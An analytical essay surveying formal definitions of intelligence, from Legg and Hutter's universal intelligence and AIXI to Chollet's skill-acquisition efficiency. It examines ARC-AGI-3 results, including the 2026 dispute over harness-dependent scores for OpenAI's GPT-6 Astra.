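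Legg and Hutter checked the formula on agents whose order seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, since chess is only one environment, and not a very simple one. A basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation would outscore Deep Blue, because it can gain something from almost any environment with a pattern in it. If it also remembers its previous action, it can succeed where the reward comes from alternating between two actions. If it looks two turns ahead, it can learn to climb a playground slide, which gives no reward on the way up but a large one on the way down. Each improvement raises the score. The measure favors breadth so strongly that some other agent may beat the most intelligent one in any given environment,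 especially while the most intelligent one is still learning (Legg and Hutter, 2006, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*).

### AIXI and the place of humans

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years earlier. On each turn, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, giving more weight to simpler ones and to those that made the past observations more probable. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, assuming that it will also choose well on later turns. No real machine can do this, because no program can compute *K*, and even if one could, the calculation would take far too long.

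AIXI gets the top score, as expected, because Legg and Hutter derived their formula from the theory of AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has the maximum score exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it acts in the best way possible if each environment's weight is treated as its probability.

Humans have no special place on this scale, because the formula doesn't include human abilities, a list of human tasks or an average taken from a sample of people. AIXI has the maximum score. People score lower because they make mistakes even in some simple environments, such as one that rewards correct answers to long multiplications, which a short program can describe.

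Some computer program also scores higher than any person. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a version of the measure that discounts future rewards, and prove that ordinary programs can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Such a program stores a table of what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise up to some turn. If the table covers enough turns, discounting makes the later rewards negligible. Since people score below AIXI, some such program scores above them. Humans therefore aren't the maximum possible intelligence on this definition, though the proof doesn't help anyone build the program, because the table would be far too large to store and nobody knows how to calculate its entries.

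Nobody knows how high people would score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but were unsure about more complex ones, because much of the human brain specializes in processing information from the human senses. They thought people might not score very highly compared with some learning programs. They also noted that if someone proved that no feasible machine could score above a certain limit, and people scored above it, human thought would have to involve something that no computer can reproduce, though they knew of no such limit.

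### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among the virtues of their definition. But someone has to choose the reference machine, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two agents.

As an invented example, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on one reference machine. On another machine, the first environment has the longest program and the third has the shortest.

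| Environment | Agent A's value | Agent B's value | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| A's total score | | | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| B's total score | | | 0.475 | 0.5125 |

A is more intelligent than B on machine 1, where A's excellence in environment X has a large weight. On machine 2, B is nearly twice as intelligent as A, although neither agent's behavior changes.

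Kolmogorov complexity itself has some protection against this problem. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a program that translates between them, so switching machines can lengthen the shortest programs by at most the translator's length. For a file with a complexity of a billion bits, a 100-bit translator makes no practical difference. But universal intelligence weights each environment by 2 to the power of −*K*, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or more than a million trillion trillion. The translator's length matters most for the simplest environments, which also have the most weight.

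Even ordinary programming languages would favour different agents if used as reference machines. Legg and Veness (2011) give the examples of Lisp and Prolog in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A reference machine like Lisp, which is good at handling lists, would give more weight to environments with a list-like structure, while one like Prolog, which is good at handling logical rules, would give more weight to environments that follow such rules. It is hard to see why either should be the standard for intelligence.

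Leike and Hutter show how severe the problem can be by giving AIXI itself a bad reference machine. The reference machine determines the probability AIXI initially assigns to each environment. For any behaviour that a program can follow, such as always doing nothing, there is an environment that is normal as long as the agent keeps to that behaviour, but gives no reward forever after the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has a very short program, so AIXI initially assigns it a probability close to one.

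AIXI then never learns otherwise, because as long as it obeys, it observes exactly what it would in a normal world. If it is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, it expects a reward of at most 0.01 from disobeying, so it will obey whenever it expects more than that from obeying. In a task that rewards correct predictions of binary digits, this AIXI could keep getting only a third of them right, although tossing a coin would get half.

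Similar constructions show that, whatever reference machine the examiner uses for the measure, some version of AIXI built with a different machine scores almost as badly as any agent can. Conversely, for any AIXI, there is a reference machine for the measure on which that AIXI scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. To prove this, Leike and Hutter give nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. They also prove that any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum intelligence on some reference machine.

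Leike and Hutter conclude from their proofs that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Hutter himself invented AIXI and helped devise the universal intelligence measure.

The obvious fix is to rule out unnatural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to do it. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another and proved that the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but that leaves open which machine should be the standard, and it might not exclude the bad ones. In the example with the 99% fear of hell, the bad machine needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. The translator in the other direction can be short too, if the behaviour that the bad machine enforces is as simple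 as doing nothing.

The measure is still useful once people have agreed on a reference machine, because it gives every agent a definite score that doesn't depend on who is judging. It also replaces infinitely many weights with one choice, which makes it harder to adjust the weights in favour of a particular agent. But that choice can decide almost any comparison between agents. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment rewards one and punishes the other at that point, and some reference machine gives that environment most of the weight. Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates another over the full set of computable environments, so no ranking holds for every choice of weights.

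Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. That may be true of the machines people would choose, though the proofs don't guarantee it. Legg and Veness suggest instead choosing a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. The score would then measure how well an agent handles problems that really occur. Humans would presumably do much better on such a machine than on one that favours abstract symbol puzzles, since their senses and brains evolved in the real world. Whether an artificial agent surpasses humans in universal intelligence could therefore depend on which of these two sensible choices the examiner makes.

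### No free lunch, and generality relative to tasks

A more radical objection is that no agent can be better than another in general. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, associated with the mathematician David Wolpert, all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. For example, a program might see the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and have to predict the third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, 0 0 is followed by 0 as often as by 1, and the same is true of every other beginning, so any program would be right half the time on average.

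Legg and Hutter reply that the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to their measure, because they don't treat all environments as equally likely. This is correct, and it shows how much their definition depends on Occam's razor. Learning from experience helps only if the world has patterns, and the weights ensure that environments with simple patterns count the most. Leike and Hutter's results don't make the theorems apply, but they show that what counts as simple depends on the reference machine.

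*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AGI, defining it as a yes-or-no property that an agent can have only relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. An agent qualifies if it meets nine conditions, including succeeding on most tasks, adapting to new ones, benefiting from earlier experience and being able to combine its skills.

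Majumdar proves that the same agent can be an AGI for one set of task probabilities and not for another. The proof uses an agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent is an AGI if the first task is the only one that ever occurs, but not if the second is. The result depends on the weights, as in the example with agents A and B, but here it is a yes or no instead of a score, and the weights have to come from someone's judgement of which tasks matter.

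Majumdar also argues that being an AGI is fragile, because arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities of tasks can make an agent stop being one. The proof doesn't support such a strong claim. Suppose an agent may fail on 5% of tasks and still count as general. If it currently never fails, and a task it can't do starts to come up 1% of the time, it still succeeds 99% of the time and counts as general. The proof works only if the change in probability is larger than the tolerated failure rate.

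Majumdar also proves that no program can correctly judge, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. Majumdar concludes that a machine can't safely improve itself by certifying that each new version is still general. But a theorem about all possible agents doesn't rule out proving things about a particular agent, or gathering good evidence by testing it.

Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive a category error unless they specify the tasks. This condition is reasonable but not hard to meet. For example, OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, which a forecaster could turn into a list of jobs weighted by wages. Others might prefer different weights, but the prediction would be clear enough to turn out true or false.

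### Objections about computing and goals

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, even with the reference machine fixed. The calculation requires finding the shortest program that describes each environment, which means knowing what all the shorter programs do. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which ones.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although they can check for only a limited number of patterns. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could have designed a completely regular sequence that passed them all. Likewise, a definition of intelligence should state the ideal, and researchers should then look for better ways to estimate it. This is a good answer as far as Carnap's criterion of exactness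 goes, but for the definition to be fruitful as well, the estimates have to be good enough for us to learn something from them.

Another complaint is that the amount of computation an agent uses has no effect on its score. The formula depends only on which action an agent takes in each situation, so an agent that needs a century for each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Legg and Hutter discuss the philosopher Ned Block's example of a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Most people would hesitate to call such a machine intelligent, but Legg and Hutter accept that it would be if it could succeed in a wide range of environments. They respond similarly to John Searle's complaint that a machine might give all the right answers without understanding anything. In their view, the score already includes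 any improvement in performance that understanding brings, and they see no practical reason to care about understanding that brings none.

Several experts include limited resources in their definitions of intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, defined it as the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. The example is persuasive about brain size, but it doesn't settle whether speed matters, since many people would call someone who solves the same problems in half the time more intelligent. Legg and Hutter point out that universal intelligence depends on how quickly an agent learns from data, because an agent that needs many turns to find a pattern misses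 rewards in the meantime. Learning speed is only part of skill-acquisition efficiency, which also accounts for what the agent knew beforehand.

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) raise the more basic objection that Legg and Hutter's framework assumes the agent, the environment, the boundary between them and the goal all exist before the test begins. They think this leaves out the most interesting part of intelligence, which is working out what the problems are before solving any. A baby, for example, learns to talk although nothing it says at first is clear. They propose studying how a system becomes intelligent, including how it comes to have goals and to distinguish itself from its surroundings.

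They also say the framework excludes environments that contain other intelligent agents, whose goals may change as they interact. This seems mistaken. The set already includes such environments, because a computer could simulate one with other programs in it, even programs that learn and change their goals. The point about goals is stronger. An environment could reward an agent for finding good research problems, but its designer would already have decided what makes a research problem good.

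Legg and Hutter knew that rewards don't really come from the environment. A burn, for example, hurts because of how the human body interprets it, and is not good or bad in itself. They thought the most accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they made it part of the environment for simplicity. They did not want the agent to control its own rewards, because the perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward at all times, as a person might do with drugs.

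Weinbaum and Veitas admit that the concept of intelligence becomes harder to make concrete and formal as they remove these assumptions. They say open-ended intelligence "can never be spoken of clearly", and no one could use it to decide whether a machine had surpassed humans. Their objection is best taken as a limit on what universal intelligence covers. An agent with a high score would be very good at pursuing goals but might not find any worth pursuing.

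### Attempts to turn the definition into a test

The first usable test based on ideas like these was the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, before the formula appeared. It asks people to continue sequences of letters, as many IQ tests do, but ranks the questions by a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for running time. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter report that the results for humans were intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that test-takers only watch and predict, and never have to explore or act.

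In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test in which the subject does act. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate of the subject's intelligence, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. They meant it for any subject, including animals, robots and extraterrestrials. The test draws its environments at random, and they suggested balancing the rewards so that a subject that acts at random would score zero.

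Legg and Veness tried to approximate universal intelligence more directly. They chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as the reference machine and generated random programs in it to serve as environments. They did not have to calculate any weights, because each additional bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so short programs come up more often. They stopped any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, since it might never finish. They also ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that random behaviour would average zero.

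Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order they had expected. The random agent came last, followed by one that only tracked which action had brought the most reward on average. Three versions of Q-learning did better. Q-learning is a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, and updates it as rewards come in. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first. However, it learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials, so the ranking depended on the length of the trial. Letting MC-AIXI do more planning consistently raised its score.

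The order stayed much the same when Legg and Veness made small changes to the reference machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. This is some evidence that a sensible machine will give sensible results. But they tried only one language, BF, and they called the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. They also judged the results sensible because the results matched what they already believed about a few simple programs. The experiment could not show whether the method works for comparing programs with people.

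Javier Insa-Cabrera, working with Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others, made that comparison in 2011. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, his master's thesis (Insa Cabrera, 2011), describes the design. Each environment is a small set of cells, and the subject can move between some of them. Two objects, Good and Evil, also move around, each repeating a fixed pattern. Sharing a cell with Good brings a reward, and sharing one with Evil brings a penalty. To do well, the subject has to predict where Good will go next.

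Insa Cabrera first tried the environments on programs alone. In one environment with eight cells, after 10,000 turns, an agent moving at random scored about 0 per turn on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. An agent that moved to wherever it could see Good averaged about 0.5. Q-learning slowly reached about 0.625, and a program that could see Good's and Evil's next moves reached about 0.83. Across 300 random environments, Q-learning did worse as the environments' estimated complexity rose, while the other programs, which don't learn, were hardly affected. This suggests that the test measured how well a program learns patterns of different complexity.

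The test for people had to be much shorter. It had seven environments of three to nine cells each, with 20 turns in the smallest and 80 in the largest. There were 350 turns in all, or about 20 minutes at four seconds a turn. People saw neutral symbols on a screen, with an arrow to show whether each reward was good or bad. They did not see their running total, because it might have discouraged some and made others complacent. Q-learning did the same exercises separately, but it had two advantages. Insa Cabrera had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, and the algorithm received a tidy description of which objects were in which cells.

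Legg and Veness report that people did no better than Q-learning, an algorithm that is little more than a table of numbers with a rule for updating them. A machine doing well on a measure is not enough reason to dismiss it, but this result casts doubt on the measure because in 2011 nobody on either side of the debate about machine intelligence thought Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suspect that people did poorly because the environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than humans. People also could not use most of what they know about objects, language and other people.

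Better environments might give a different result, but the full measure could have the same problem. On a simple reference machine, short programs get much of the weight, and almost 40% of the environments that Legg and Veness's method generated came from programs of ten symbols or fewer. So people may really have fairly low universal intelligence when measured with such a machine, as Legg and Hutter suspected. Many machines could then score higher than humans on this measure while being much less intelligent in the ordinary sense.

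## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

An agent's universal intelligence depends only on how it behaves, so ability built in by developers counts as much as ability the agent learned. For example, Insa Cabrera had tuned Q-learning's settings before the 2011 comparison with people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that help of this kind can give a machine almost any level of skill without making it intelligent. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

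### Buying skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill through either built-in knowledge or training data. Deep Blue's engineers built in knowledge of chess. To show how data can also produce skill, Chollet imagines a program that stores a good action for every situation it has seen and, in a new situation, copies the action from the most similar one. This program can barely cope with anything unfamiliar, but with unlimited examples it could master any video game.

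OpenAI Five, a program for the team strategy game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

Such victories mislead us because people can become skilled only by learning, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. In Deep Blue's case, the engineers did the learning. Chollet considers such a program "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" used to write down a proof.

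The important question is then how new a situation can be before a system fails. Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalization, a system's ability to handle situations unlike those it has met before.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing new, because the program already covers every case | Playing noughts and crosses by checking every possible game |
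| Local | New cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across many related tasks | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | New tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | Humans, and possibly some other animals |

These degrees roughly match the psychologists' hierarchy of abilities, with local generalization at the level of narrow skills and extreme generalization at the level of *g*. In 2019, Chollet thought even the most advanced AI had arguably not reached broad generalization. He also required a test's tasks to be new to both the system and its developers, since developers who knew the tasks could solve them and write the answers into the program.

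Even extreme generalization has limits. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness: fit people do well at many sports, but nobody is fit for the surface of Venus. Human minds are similarly specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and measures intelligence over a chosen range of tasks, preferably those that matter to humans. He sees no reason why human efficiency should be the maximum, so a machine could surpass us by learning the same tasks more efficiently or by learning a wider range of them.

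### The formula

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet bases his formula on Kolmogorov complexity. He takes the shortest program that performs a task well enough, here called the solution, and measures three quantities relative to its length.

- Priors (*P*) are how much of the solution the system already contains before it starts training. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing a lot of history costs a system almost nothing on a geometry puzzle.
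- Experience (*E*) is how much relevant information the system receives during training that is new to it. If it fails to absorb something, the same information counts again the next time.
- Generalization difficulty (*GD*) is how much of the solution is still missing if we combine what the system knew at the start with the simplest program that gets all the training examples right.

The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then

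$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

where *T* is a task, θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. *C* is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of that course. Leaving out the weights, each task contributes skill times generalization difficulty, divided by priors plus experience.

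Suppose, with invented numbers, that three systems all reach a skill of 1 on a task, with a value of 1. The first has a fifth of the solution built in and learns the rest from its training, so *P* + *E* = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. If the generalization difficulty is 0.6, it scores 0.6. The second is the same except that it has to see everything twice, so *P* + *E* = 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8, and it scores 0.33. The third has the whole solution built in, so its generalization difficulty is 0 and it scores 0, even though it is as skilled as the others.

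Generalization difficulty sharply distinguishes Chollet's definition from Legg and Hutter's, in which intelligence consists largely of preferring simple explanations. In Chollet's example, a program has to label points on a line after being trained on two of them, −0.75, which is "false", and 0.15, which is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. On this view, an intelligent system keeps information that it doesn't need yet. A question like "2, 4, 6, 8, what comes next?" would add nothing to the score, because the simplest rule that fits the examples also gives the answer.

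One objection is that people who have stopped learning can still be intelligent. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes this point about a similar measure, the useful structure a system gains for the energy it uses while learning. A trained system that no longer learns has zero efficiency, but it doesn't follow that it has zero intelligence. Chollet would say that such a system has skill, and that the intelligence lies in the process that produced the skill. This is consistent, but it departs from ordinary use, since most people would call a doctor who can diagnose difficult cases intelligent even if she could learn nothing new. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that.

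An efficiency measure also depends on which resources it counts. Chollet counts information, but he mentions computing power, time, energy and risk as alternatives. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes dividing the skill gained by the combined data, energy, development and time used, and gives credit only while the system keeps itself in working order, as living things must. Combining these resources requires deciding how much a joule counts relative to a training example, so this measure needs its own weights.

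### Adaptation and the artificial scientist

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) similarly defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, a program that sorts a list needs no intelligence, because it has a perfect procedure and enough time to run it. Wang is interested in systems with limited speed and memory that can face new tasks on any subject at any moment, often with deadlines. Such a system can't find perfect solutions, but it can use its past experience to do as well as possible with the knowledge and resources it has.

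Adaptation in this sense is an attempt, which may fail. A system that adjusts sensibly to its experience still counts as adaptive even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse. An intelligent agent therefore doesn't stop being intelligent because of bad luck like that of Legg and Hutter's player, who was shot for saying yes. It also means that a system could be intelligent and hardly ever succeed. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success a slightly larger role, which would better fit how we talk about animals and human experts.

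Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, relates this view to Chollet's. If *S*(*t*) is how well a system solves problems at time *t*, its intelligence corresponds to *S*′(*t*), the rate at which that score changes with experience. An adult's score is a fair guide to how fast that person learned, because people start life with roughly similar abilities. But machines can start at any level of ability, so we can't infer how fast a machine learns from its score at one moment.

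Wang also doubts that "superintelligence" means much under this definition. A machine could solve far more problems than we can, but if it followed the same principles of adaptation, it would not have a higher kind of intelligence.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang's definition and treats intelligence as the ability to adapt, including how quickly a system adapts and how much energy it needs. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This comparison doesn't require weighting the tasks, but it can't rank two systems if each can do something the other can't. Bennett defines AGI as an "artificial scientist" that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to choose its own priorities, plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge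 against using it. This standard is higher than Chollet's because most people are not scientists.

Bennett objects that Chollet's measure is as subjective as Legg and Hutter's, because it also depends on the choice of reference machine. But the problem is less severe in Chollet's formula, which uses ratios of program lengths instead of putting the length in an exponent. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters when the solution is a million bits long, though it matters a great deal when the solution is 200 bits long. Bennett's broader point is that a program's success also depends on the body or hardware through which it acts, which Chollet's formula doesn't address.

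### From puzzles to games

Nobody can apply Chollet's formula directly, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed. Alongside the formula, he published a benchmark of 1,000 puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no language and rely only on knowledge that humans may have from birth, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be compared. If people and machines start with much the same relevant knowledge, differences in their scores should reflect how well they learn.

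The benchmark stayed hard for years. In the first competition, in 2020, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Later models that reason at length before answering did much better, on this test and on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that some of this skill came from training on similar puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a model can generate millions of such puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numerical code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

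ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The foundation published 25 games and kept the other 110 private, and it deliberately gave the private games different mechanics.

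To check that people could learn the games, the foundation invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two people completed.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person could solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who played one of these games solved it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. In total, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

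### Scoring by actions

Chollet suggested in 2019 that a better test would measure how much feedback a system needs before it can do a task reliably. ARC-AGI-3 approximates this by counting a player's actions, including exploratory ones. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the machine's number of actions. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A level the machine doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games.

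When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best human on each level. This made the score too sensitive to luck, so in April the foundation changed the baseline to the median player among those who had completed the level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on one level could make up for weaker play on another. The maximum for a whole game remained 100%, so a perfect total doesn't require beating the baseline on every level.

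At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The April revision raised scores by only about half a percentage point, too little to explain the later scores.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported results on September 3 for 55 of the private games, using the median baseline. The foundation ran the model at six reasoning-effort settings and with two harnesses.

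| Reasoning effort | Score with standard harness | Score with provider adapter | Approximate cost with standard harness | Approximate cost with provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
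| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra scored 98.6% in the adapter run at maximum effort, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Once it had worked out how a game operated, it usually played efficiently. The foundation had expected that even a machine able to finish the games would need far more exploration than people.

People were still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus for solving it. Astra was therefore a more efficient learner than people in terms of actions, but less efficient in terms of money.

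Later results are higher still. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% with a provider adapter. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline. The competition score is weaker evidence of general intelligence because the developers knew what kind of test they were preparing for.

### The dispute over the harness

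The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. After each move, the model keeps only its written reply, so the reply must include anything it will need later. Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand of its own, which recorded positions, rules and planned moves. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

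*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points. Constantin also criticizes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. Constantin adds that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after Astra's launch, separately from the foundation's change to the scoring in April.

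In the spring, the foundation had planned to keep harnesses out of its official results because developers can write their own understanding of a game into the software. This concern was reasonable, since a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation now publishes scores from both the standard harness and provider adapters, and believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard one.

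OpenAI's adapter supplies no strategy for the games, so the Duke example doesn't discredit Astra's 99.9%. The adapter gives the model access to its own earlier thinking, as the human testers had to theirs. With the standard harness, the model plays more like a person who forgets everything except their notes after each move. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter score is fairer for comparing models with people. Bennett's point about bodies applies here too, because the score belongs to the model and harness together, and neither would have achieved it alone.

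### Does training count as experience?

Counting actions leaves out everything Astra learned before it saw the games. Chollet's definition includes this earlier learning, but how much that learning matters depends on what we consider the learner to be.

If the learner is the trained model, its training is part of its priors, and the formula counts only what is relevant to the task. The games are meant to be unlike anything a player has seen, so most of what Astra knows about law or chemistry shouldn't count against it. People also bring relevant knowledge, from years of handling objects and perhaps from playing other video games. On this reading, the number of actions is a reasonable substitute for *P* + *E* if the games are unfamiliar, but that is hard to be sure of. The foundation had released three of them by July 2025, and by the following April people had submitted nearly a million scorecards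 for the public games, so any developer could have trained a model on imitations. The private games have different mechanics, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

The learner could also be the process that trained the model. One of Chollet's own examples of an intelligent system is an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, and he treats the resulting network as only a "skill program". On this view, Astra's training counts as experience, and the number of moves it makes in a game is little evidence of how efficiently it acquired its abilities. This is close to Bach's complaint that today's systems need to read far more than a person does.

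But Astra isn't just a finished skill program, because it produces new skills itself. In a separate test where it could write code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one that accounted for combat, then one that predicted the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. Chollet's distinction between the learner and its product works well for Deep Blue, but a model that learns during use is both. We can reasonably say that Astra learns new games efficiently and that OpenAI's training process was an inefficient way to produce such a learner.

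### Has the definition's own test been passed?

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal, while real problems are often open-ended. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that this kind of benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

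There is also a serious case for counting Astra's result as evidence of AGI. The foundation designed the test around its own definition and said in advance that a machine would beat it by matching human efficiency, on average, in private games it had not seen before. Astra played half of the private games and met that standard in them. In April, the foundation had also presented its human data as evidence that AGI had not arrived, so passing the test should count in favour of AGI if failing it counted against. Astra also did far better than a typical person, since the human baseline excludes everyone who failed to finish a level, and people failed to complete even the easier public games more than half the time.

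The foundation's position is still consistent. A system that can learn whatever a human can learn should be able to learn these games, so one that fails is missing something. A system that succeeds may still lack other abilities, because 55 games are a small sample of everything humans can learn. Chollet wrote that a good benchmark should predict performance outside the test, and there is some evidence that this one doesn't predict enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, expects of its employees. Even so, people who cited the scores below 1% as a reason to think AGI was far away have lost that reason and should reconsider.

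The foundation says the gap it measures keeps changing, and it intends to keep making new tests. It is considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and produce open-ended innovation. Few of the people who came to the test centre in San Francisco could do either, so such a test would compare machines with someone closer to Bennett's scientist than to an ordinary person.

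## Intelligence as a hierarchy of concepts

A scientist needs more than the ability to learn quickly, because new theories often depend on concepts that nobody had before. These concepts usually build on older ones. For example, velocity is the rate at which position changes, and acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes. Under the last of the four main definitions, intelligence is the ability to build such a hierarchy, and a mind is more intelligent if it can form higher-level concepts, connect them to experience and use them.

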